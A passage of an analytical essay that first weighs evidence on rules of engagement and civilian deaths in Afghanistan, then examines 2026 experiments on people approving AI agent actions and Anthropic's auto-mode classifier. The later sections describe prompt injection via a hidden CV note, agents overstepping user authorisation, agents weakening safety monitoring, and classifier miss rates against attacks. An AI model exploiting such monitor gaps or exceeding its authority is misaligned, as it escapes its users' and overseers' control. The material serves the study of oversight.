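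McKiernan's rules are a better test of the effect of written rules alone. From December 2008 he prohibited most strikes on homes, yet the ratio stayed around 0.04 for the next five months. It may have been higher in 2008, but the tracking cell's data for that year are too patchy to tell. With that reservation, strict written rules seem to have had little effect until soldiers saw that a commander could lose his job and that his successor cared about the subject. McChrystal's emphasis and his written rules came within 17 days of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

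ISAF units may also have become less careful about reporting, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain most of the decline. The casualty records began with the units, which had to send a first report within four hours of an incident, a second within a day and, if anybody had died, a third within three days. Once their general had made preventing civilian harm a priority, they had more reason to leave casualties out. The tracking cell checked its records against press reports, which would catch a bombed wedding but probably not a farmer hit on a remote road. However, a broader count also fell. Felter and Shapiro report that casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces dropped by 28 percent in the year after McChrystal's orders, and deaths from air attacks by more than a third.

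The restrictions also protected the Taliban. Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths, because fighters who escaped an air strike could go on to plant bombs. Civilian deaths that UNAMA attributed to insurgents rose from 1,533 in 2009 to 2,041 in 2010. Kolenda puts the deaths caused by international forces at 828 in 2008 and says that ISAF's reforms had reduced them by 69 percent by 2012, or about 570 fewer a year. On these figures, the rules still saved many lives on balance if they caused a tenth of the increase in insurgent killings, but very few if they caused all of it.

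The larger share is hard to believe, because thousands of additional American troops were moving into Taliban strongholds in those years and would have set off more fighting under any rules. The insurgents' steady ratio of 0.15 does not resolve the question either, because a Taliban fighter who survives adds to both combat incidents and casualties, and so can do a great deal of harm without changing the ratio.

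### More bombs or deadlier ones

The trend reversed after 2016. Using UNAMA's counts, Crawford found that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose from 127 in 2016 to 546 in 2019. Over the same period, the number of weapons that aircraft released rose from 1,337 to 7,423, according to the US Air Force. Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose* gives the deaths for the years between.

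| Year | Civilian deaths from international air strikes | Weapons released | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 127 | 1,337 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | 154 | 4,361 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 393 | 7,362 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 546 | 7,423 | 7.4 |

More bombing accounted for the whole increase in civilian deaths between 2016 and 2019. At the 2016 rate of deaths per weapon, the weapons released in 2019 would have killed about 705 civilians, which is more than the actual toll, so the average bomb had become somewhat less deadly. On this reading, approving officers were checking each strike about as well as before but had many more strikes to check.

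The figures for the middle years undermine this reading. Mattis announced the end of the proximity requirement in October 2017, so most of that year's bombing was under the old rule. From 2017 to 2019, the number of weapons rose by 70 percent, while deaths per weapon doubled. From 2018 to 2019, the bombing hardly increased, but civilian deaths rose by 153. Most of the increase in deaths from 2017 to 2019 came from deadlier strikes.

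Neither year is clearly the right starting point. The 2016 rate is based on few deaths, and a single strike that killed 30 people would account for more than two of the 9.5. The 2017 rate may have been unusually low for reasons unrelated to checking, such as more bombing in uninhabited areas. Defenders of the rule change had argued that planned attacks on camps far from any fighting would be safer for civilians than rushed strikes in a firefight. The rising rate does not support that argument, but refuting it would require a count of deaths by type of target.

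UNAMA's publications are consistent with Crawford's series. UNAMA attributed 559 civilian deaths to international forces in 2019, which leaves 13 from causes other than air strikes. Clark, in *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes*, an analysis of UNAMA's report on 2018, notes that casualties from air operations reached a record that year and that international forces carried out most of those operations. Because Crawford took her figures from UNAMA, this agreement confirms that she used them correctly, but not that UNAMA counted every death.

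Gul reported a larger figure of 700 civilians killed by air strikes in 2019, which presumably includes about 154 deaths caused by the Afghan Air Force. That force became more important once the Americans had nearly stopped bombing. It killed 86 civilians in the first half of 2020 and 70 more in the next three months. A former adviser to the Afghan government said that the force's tips often came from tribal rivalries. The US military's spokesman said he had seen "an extraordinary amount of effort and care" in Afghan operations. A count of American strikes alone would show almost complete success in 2020, but it would leave out the civilians killed by Afghan pilots, whom the US had trained and equipped and who were killing civilians faster than before.

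### 546 deaths or 97

For the year in which UNAMA counted 546 deaths from international air strikes, the US military accepted responsibility for 97. Airwars' *Pentagon concedes 211 more civilian deaths across four war zones* (2020) reports that, with ground operations included, the military acknowledged 108 deaths in Afghanistan. These occurred in 57 incidents, 14 of which involved ground forces.

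According to Just Security's *Grading DOD's Annual Civilian Casualties Report* (2020), the military received 541 reports of civilian casualties in Afghanistan that year, 236 of them from charities and international organisations, and judged 57 credible. Several reports can describe one strike, so the military did not necessarily reject nine in ten incidents. It attributed the gap to outside groups' uneven methods and said its own information was more complete.

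This argument has some merit, since the military knows where its aircraft were and what they dropped, while a villager may not know whose bomb hit his house. But drone footage does not show who was under the roof, and the Pentagon was often unwilling or unable to collect the evidence that outside groups gathered on the ground. Just Security gives other reasons for the gap. The Pentagon demanded too much evidence before calling a report credible, as its internal study had found, and it defined combatants more broadly than others did. American counts in general also leave out the CIA's secret attacks, as The Intercept (2021) pointed out.

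A more recent count has the same weakness. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which covers 2025, acknowledges 153 deaths from three air strikes in Yemen. Investigators visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the areas were contested. They were still assessing 15 other incidents reported by outside groups. The report also acknowledges eight civilians killed in an operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018. Investigators had site visits and witness interviews for that case, but the acknowledgement came more than seven years after the deaths. By then, the officers who planned the operation had probably long since left their posts, too early for anyone to show them what had gone wrong.

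By the American count, aircraft killed one Afghan civilian for every 77 weapons they released in 2019, while UNAMA's count implies one for every 14. A commander who believes the American figure will reasonably see little need for another approval step. The American count of 97 deaths is about 18 percent of UNAMA's 546, close to the one-fifth of harms that the manager in the earlier break-even example noticed when he cancelled a worthwhile review.

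The military tends to miss a particular kind of death. This is worse than missing the same share of deaths every year, which would still let it see whether things were getting better or worse. Airwars found that almost all the deaths the US accepted in Iraq and Syria for 2019 came to light because pilots and analysts reported them, with outside sources cited only three times. Pilots and analysts can report a civilian who walks into view after the bomb has left the aircraft, but rarely a family they never saw. The next approving officer will therefore learn from the casualty records to watch for passers-by, but will learn little about people indoors. Just Security argues that the estimates planners prepare before a strike will also stay wrong as long as the military fails to identify the civilians it has already killed.

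### Whether restraint cost soldiers their lives

Critics of ISAF's directives argued that any restriction beyond the law of war is self-defeating and kills more American troops. They had reason to think so, because a soldier who cannot call for a missile has to deal with the gunman some other way. A senior British non-commissioned officer in Sangin, one of the most dangerous districts in Helmand, told reporters that people were shooting at his men "and we are not allowed to shoot back", though he agreed that ISAF had killed too many civilians before.

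Kolenda tried to check the claim with figures on troop deaths. He looked at deaths in ground fighting, where soldiers would most likely have called for air strikes or artillery, and adjusted for the size of the force. The rate was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before the first directive. American deaths per deployed soldier in such fighting fell by 26 percent from 2010 to 2011 and were still 22 percent below the 2010 level in 2012. Civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41 percent between 2010 and 2012. Troops and civilians both became safer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that making one group safer always endangers the other.

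The comparison between 2006 and 2012 leaves out the period that critics complained about most. Troop deaths rose sharply around 2009, when McChrystal's directive came into force. Kolenda thinks the most likely reason is that newly arrived American units were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in Wardak, Helmand and Kandahar, and this probably does explain much of the rise. But the surge and the directive came at almost the same time, and a national rate cannot separate their effects. The later improvement is just as ambiguous, because it followed Petraeus's order of August 2010, which was stricter in some ways and looser in others.

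Dividing by all deployed soldiers can also distort the measure, because it counts a clerk at a large base the same as a rifleman, and the mix of the two changed as the force grew. Kolenda looks only at ground fighting, so he leaves out most deaths from roadside bombs. Including them might strengthen or undermine his case, since restraint could have led to more bombs by letting more Taliban escape, or to fewer by leaving fewer families wanting revenge. Condra and colleagues found that bomb attacks showed the clearest rise after ISAF harmed civilians.

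The net effect of restraint on soldiers' deaths depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, as an invented example shows. Suppose headquarters refuses 100 requests for fire, 20 of which would each have harmed two civilians. If each incident avoided prevents one attack, and one attack in 50 kills a soldier, the refusals save 0.4 soldiers. If each prevents only 0.18 attacks, as the coefficient seems to imply, they save 0.07. If the refusals also led to one soldier's death, ISAF would lose more soldiers than it saved by either estimate, while sparing 40 civilians. Restraint could still be right, and could help win the war by keeping the Afghan government and public on ISAF's side, but the prospect of fewer attacks might not be enough to justify it to the troops.

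Petraeus's August 2010 order offers a better way to test the critics' claim, because it removed restrictions that some commanders had added and others had not. If those restrictions were getting soldiers killed, losses should have fallen more after the order in units that had them than in units that did not, provided the units were fighting in similar places. None of these studies makes that comparison, which would need records of each unit's local rules as well as its casualties.

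### The cause of the rule changes

None of these studies identifies why the rules changed. Condra and colleagues measured what followed civilian casualties, Felter and Shapiro measured casualties before and after a new directive, and Kolenda compared troop losses between years. Crawford offers an explanation for the loosening of 2017, but bases it on the timing and on officials' aims. Her death counts would look the same whether Mattis wanted to force the Taliban to negotiate, to protect Afghan soldiers, or to give his commanders more freedom to fight.

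Not knowing why the rules changed also makes the effects harder to measure. Commanders tended to tighten the rules after an especially deadly strike, when the next month would usually look better under any rules, so a new directive can get credit for a return to normal. A government that wants to escalate will probably relax the rules and order more bombing together, so looser rules can get blamed for harm caused by the extra bombing. A statistician would want dozens of rule changes, some of them made for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Afghanistan had about seven, and most came with a new commander, a different number of troops or a new strategy.

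## Experiments on people who must approve machine actions

In the Afghan records, the effect of a rule could not be separated from the effects of everything else that changed with it. An experimenter can keep the requirement fixed, plant a bad request and see who stops it. Several research teams did this in 2026 with people overseeing AI agents.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

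The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused.

It follows that both checks stopped 137 commands and missed 110. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. That 5 percent is just six commands, but the pattern fits the problem Ghanem's formula describes, in which the same errors are hard for both checkers to catch. A person who reviews only what a machine has already passed may therefore add even less than their own catch rate suggests.

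People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain what determined how long a session lasted or when the dangerous prompt appeared. If testers who read carefully worked slowly and saw fewer prompts, the late figure would mostly describe the careless ones. For example, if a third of the testers always caught 41 percent of dangerous commands and the rest always caught 5 percent, the early average would be 17 percent. If only the careless group got past 50 prompts, the average would then fall to 5 percent, even though nobody had become less attentive.

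Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a test environment that held nothing of theirs.

That last possibility is a serious limit on the experiment. A developer guarding his own company's database has more reason to read the prompt, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results cannot show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next. Anthropic also sells the product and was announcing that auto mode would become its default. Its comparison omits how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the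 same sessions, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 percent. He seems right to accept it, because developers with something to lose would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the classifier. The size of the decline over a session is much less certain than the low starting point.

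### A job to finish, or a request to judge

Other experiments found catch rates from under 10 percent to about 60 percent, and much of the difference may come from what else people were doing at the time.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people complete everyday and professional tasks with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

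In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers six Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants in the other two experiments only had to supervise. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a scripted day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned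 task.

The table gives the results for the plainest form of human review in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants in all | Their task | Bad items stopped or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 | Finish a job with an agent's help | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Write code and answer prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hand over working code | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 | Judge requests | 45% |
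| Yan | 113 | Judge actions | 59.6% |

People who only had to judge did much better than people who were answering prompts while trying to do another task. This fits the point Mitchell and colleagues make about people who are both an agent's user and its overseer. The programmers fall in between, perhaps because they also had to hand over the code they were checking. But no experiment varied the role alone, and the bad items differed in difficulty and frequency between experiments. Someone who has just refused two requests will probably look harder at the third, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

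Even an attentive reader cannot judge some requests from the prompt alone. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

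People were poor judges of their own checking. Programmers missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Three-quarters of Li's participants had felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but only 2.7 percent correctly identified an attack. A manager will therefore learn little by asking approvers whether they are still paying attention. Time was a better sign, as programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

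### When the machine gives advice

A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse an action. Military and medical systems more often present a judgement, such as "this is an enemy vehicle", for a person to accept or reject. Experiments on automation bias test whether people accept such judgements when they contradict what they have seen for themselves.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their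 identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

Some of this deference was reasonable. When two equally accurate observers disagree, each has an even chance of being right, so a person who believes the robot is as accurate as they are has no reason to expect more errors from switching. But the participants were wrong to think the robot was any good, and the experiment gave them no feedback that could have corrected this belief. A commander who never learns whom his strikes killed similarly lacks the feedback to correct misplaced trust in his intelligence sources.

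Military training may affect how people respond to machine advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. West Point selects its students as well as training them, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets also answered the survey in safety, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave under fire.

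People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethics, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is weak evidence of independence, since few people would describe their own reasoning as blind. Still, people may well defer to a machine more readily when it identifies objects in a picture than when it gives moral advice.

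Studies have disagreed about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. In a later study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half the images. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but its errors also led them to abandon correct estimates at a rate of about 7 percent. These reversals were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were more severe, because the experts relied more heavily on the AI and ended up further from the correct answer.

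The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Refusing a permission prompt also takes more work than approving it, since "yes" takes one keystroke and "no" leaves the developer to find another way to do the job.

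A research review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Human checking will therefore probably weaken as agents become more reliable, though the total harm may still fall. If an agent makes 20 harmful requests in a thousand and its user stops half of them, 10 get through. If a better agent makes only 2 and its user stops none, 2 get through.

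### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using agents reduces a person's attention and also wears away the abilities needed to supervise them. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". An operator whose machine handles all the ordinary cases gets no practice, and then has to take over in the hardest ones.

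The argument begins with the claim that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users start approving without close attention. The experiments support this claim, although Anthropic's falling catch rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Interviews suggest the same. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their oversight with risk, trust and time pressure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drew on interviews with 17 developers, but 12 of them worked at one company and most delegated fairly small tasks, which are easier to review. Interviews like these can describe the shortcuts people take, but they cannot measure a decline in oversight.

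The next step in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument is that people who hand over the thinking lose the skill. They rely on studies of deskilling, developers' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives this step only partial support. Skill clearly mattered, since beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. But participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and most people have not used coding agents long enough for their skills to decay very far.

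An older finding suggests that using an AI can have a lasting effect on a person's judgment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with help from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors after the help ended, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. They had learned a mistake rather than lost a skill, but this would also make them worse at catching that AI's errors.

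The last step is a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will weaken checking further. The reasoning is sound, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop only as a possibility and do not measure it.

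They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real but does not rule out adaptation. Dissanayake's programmers resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, so people can improve at the task within an afternoon. On present evidence, users of agents often check badly, and it is plausible but unproven that the work itself makes them worse at checking over the years.

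### What has helped

The programmers improved after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. This resembles Rasmussen's remedy of showing people where the danger lies, and the result favours it. But the programmers had also had more practice by then, and the experiment lacked a comparison group that didn't see its results.

Any such recovery may be short-lived. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and across all task orders a visible failure made no difference to later detection, so the contrast could shrink in a larger study. It does match Vaughan's account of NASA's uneventful flights.

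Better information helped more reliably. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of an approval prompt, with 20 people assigned to each. People approved 55 percent of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43 percent when it gave exact details of the command, and 32.5 percent when it gave the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth version stated the combined consequence in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who saw this version approved 24 percent of unsafe requests, but the improvement over the full log was small enough to be due to chance.

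The better prompts took longer to answer, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the final version and 16 for the plain one. At a hundred prompts a day, that is 55 minutes instead of 27. Few developers would tolerate this unless the number of prompts also fell.

The evidence that people oversee better when they have fewer, more important decisions to make is weak. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. People blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6 percent they blocked when asked about all 18 actions. In another version, participants wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the prompts to about 11. Their blocking rate for actions that exceeded the task was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about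 every action. Most of their rules required the system to ask them first, and they usually approved when it did. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Part of the gap may also come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

Yan's results show that people who face fewer prompts will not necessarily use the time saved to examine the remaining ones more closely. However, eighteen prompts in a session of about eleven minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts could still help a developer who faces hundreds.

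Warnings that interrupted users worked better than notices that did not. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 8.6 percent of people noticed an attack after a single disclaimer at the start, 20 percent with a constant reminder, and 25 percent when an alert stopped their work at a suspicious moment. The paper's text and table give different sizes for these groups, so the exact rates are doubtful. The alert requires software that can detect suspicious activity, and such software could often block the action itself.

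A more modest approach is to accept that people will approve actions carelessly and to limit what each approval permits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested this with 16 people, of whom only 3 said they read consent prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The system it tested confined each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary instead of granting unlimited use of a tool. This reduced what a careless approval authorised, although people did not check the prompts any better.

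Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among an agent's requests to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical, because it changed only the text of the prompt. Planted errors would also make it easier to compare reviewers. If only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a manager can hardly tell a reviewer who catches 80 percent from one who catches 14 percent, but with 20 planted errors, the first would miss about 4 and the second about 17. However, a reviewer may learn to spot the planted errors and still miss the agent's own mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that the practice is also a form of workplace surveillance. It is unknown whether regular planting keeps people alert over weeks.

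They also propose breaks and rotating people between tasks, but don't report measurements of how either affects the supervision of agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that even if a short rest fully restored testers' early-session performance, they would still approve about five of every six dangerous commands.

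## Approval prompts in deployed AI agents

At the start of 2026, Claude Code by default needed its user's approval for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system, which might run a test or erase a disk). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative". By November, a classifier approved or denied those requests unless the user chose otherwise. The change is unusually well documented, though nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which used them to justify the change.

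### What users did with the prompts

In March users accepted 93 percent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they were accepting 97 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users were clicking by reflex. They may well have been, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, just as General Austin's hundred approvals out of a hundred were not, because a better agent makes fewer requests that deserve a refusal. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of real requests, yet it stops around nine in ten dangerous ones in tests.

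Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of commands. People probably do read plans more closely, because a plan is in ordinary language and comes up once per task. But the gap overstates the difference in attention. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it (the menu option reads "No, keep planning"), while someone who refuses a command has usually decided that it is wrong or dangerous.

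Users' settings are stronger evidence that checking had weakened. An allow-rule gives standing permission for every command that matches a pattern. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands by hand. A rule for npm test permits little, but Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which will run whatever code it receives. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule.) The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

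A rule that allows every Python command works much like the self-defence label in the Syrian air war, because it moves actions that should be reviewed into a category exempt from review. A user who writes such a rule openly changes the requirement for their own machine, whereas approving prompts without reading them is practical drift.

Users who click through approval prompts do not necessarily trust the agent. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts because they had to keep moving, so a company that treats their approvals as a preference for fewer checks may be mistaking deadline pressure for a preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. These reports cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because few people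 report a session that went well.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic changed the written requirement in steps, and OpenAI introduced a similar option for Codex, its own coding agent, in between.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview on its Team plan; users must turn it on |
| Late April | OpenAI releases Auto-review for Codex as an option |
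| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Late October | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By November | Auto mode is the default on every plan for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor |

The October change extended auto mode well beyond programming. By then, Anthropic (2026) had also turned it on by default in Claude Science, where it lets the agent run code and call outside services without asking for approval at every step.

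In March Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. The August default mostly affected people other than those who stood to gain, because a new default affects people who have left the setting alone. Users who bypassed the checks through a saved setting or a start-up option stayed in bypass mode unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The users who were moved included careful reviewers who had never had a reason to change the setting, although they could switch back with a keystroke.

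A little evidence suggests that people wanted something narrower. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use it at all.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent proposes to delete several from the server that his colleagues share. Claude Code handles the request in this order:

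1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the command, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. Narrow allow-rules still count, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule for all Python commands.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. It sends almost everything else, including this deletion, to the classifier, which is a second language model.

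The classifier in the March design first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. It then reasoned at more length about anything it had flagged. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. Human approvers, by contrast, usually read the agent's description.

The classifier applies four levels of rules, described in Anthropic's configuration guide. Hard denials come first, and no instruction overrides them. Soft denials then block destructive actions, exceptions allow some of these, and a user's specific request can allow the rest. Here the classifier should block the deletion of the shared branches, because the developer may have meant only the copies on his own machine. If he had specifically told the agent to delete the shared branches, it could have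 gone ahead.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees prompts again. Approving the next prompted action turns auto mode back on. In March, an unattended run ended at this point because nobody was there to answer the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by November the blocked action did not run but the agent kept working.

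The built-in hard denial blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But anyone who writes a replacement list without the defaults removes even this rule.

Anthropic has changed the other rules too. The launch-day defaults, quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), blocked the agent from pushing code straight to a project's main branch because that skips review by a colleague. By November, auto mode allowed such pushes by default, though it still checked their contents. It had become stricter in other areas, and the published list of blocked actions had grown to more than forty kinds, including merging a code change that no human had approved. Users can print the current rules with one command, so outsiders can follow these changes more closely than they could follow ISAF's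 partly classified directives.

### Erosion or substitution

Auto mode is a substitution, and it is also erosion if the old check stopped more harm than the new one does.

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The hardest test used 52 real actions in which an agent, trying to be helpful, had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17 percent of these, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people had caught actions of the kind the classifier missed.

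In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Yan cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had also treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

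Anthropic compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

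These percentages depend on which sessions the system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious damage, and the system flagged all 63. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the commands that auto mode blocked tended to set off flags. Auto mode sessions also probably run longer and so have more opportunities to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

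A bigger problem is that auto mode was optional in those months, and Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. If they followed the advice, the manual sessions contained more of the work that could cause serious harm, so serious harm would be more common in them even with good reviewers. The accounts had also opted in to data sharing, so they may not be typical. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but these problems remain at the lower levels, so the comparison is only weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

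The low quality of the old check is better evidence. A user would have to stop more than four in five overreaching commands to beat even the March classifier, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Users with a Python rule were not checking the commands it covered at all. Auto mode suspends that rule, so a machine now checks those commands. For most people who had been answering prompts, auto mode probably substituted a check that stopped more harm. For the minority who read everything carefully, the change in the default rule eroded oversight unless they switched back.

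In March, Simon Willison wrote that he distrusted AI-based protection against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent, because such protection is "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach, whatever the agent decides. After improvements, auto mode missed 7 percent of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised to defeat it. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get through at least once about half the time.

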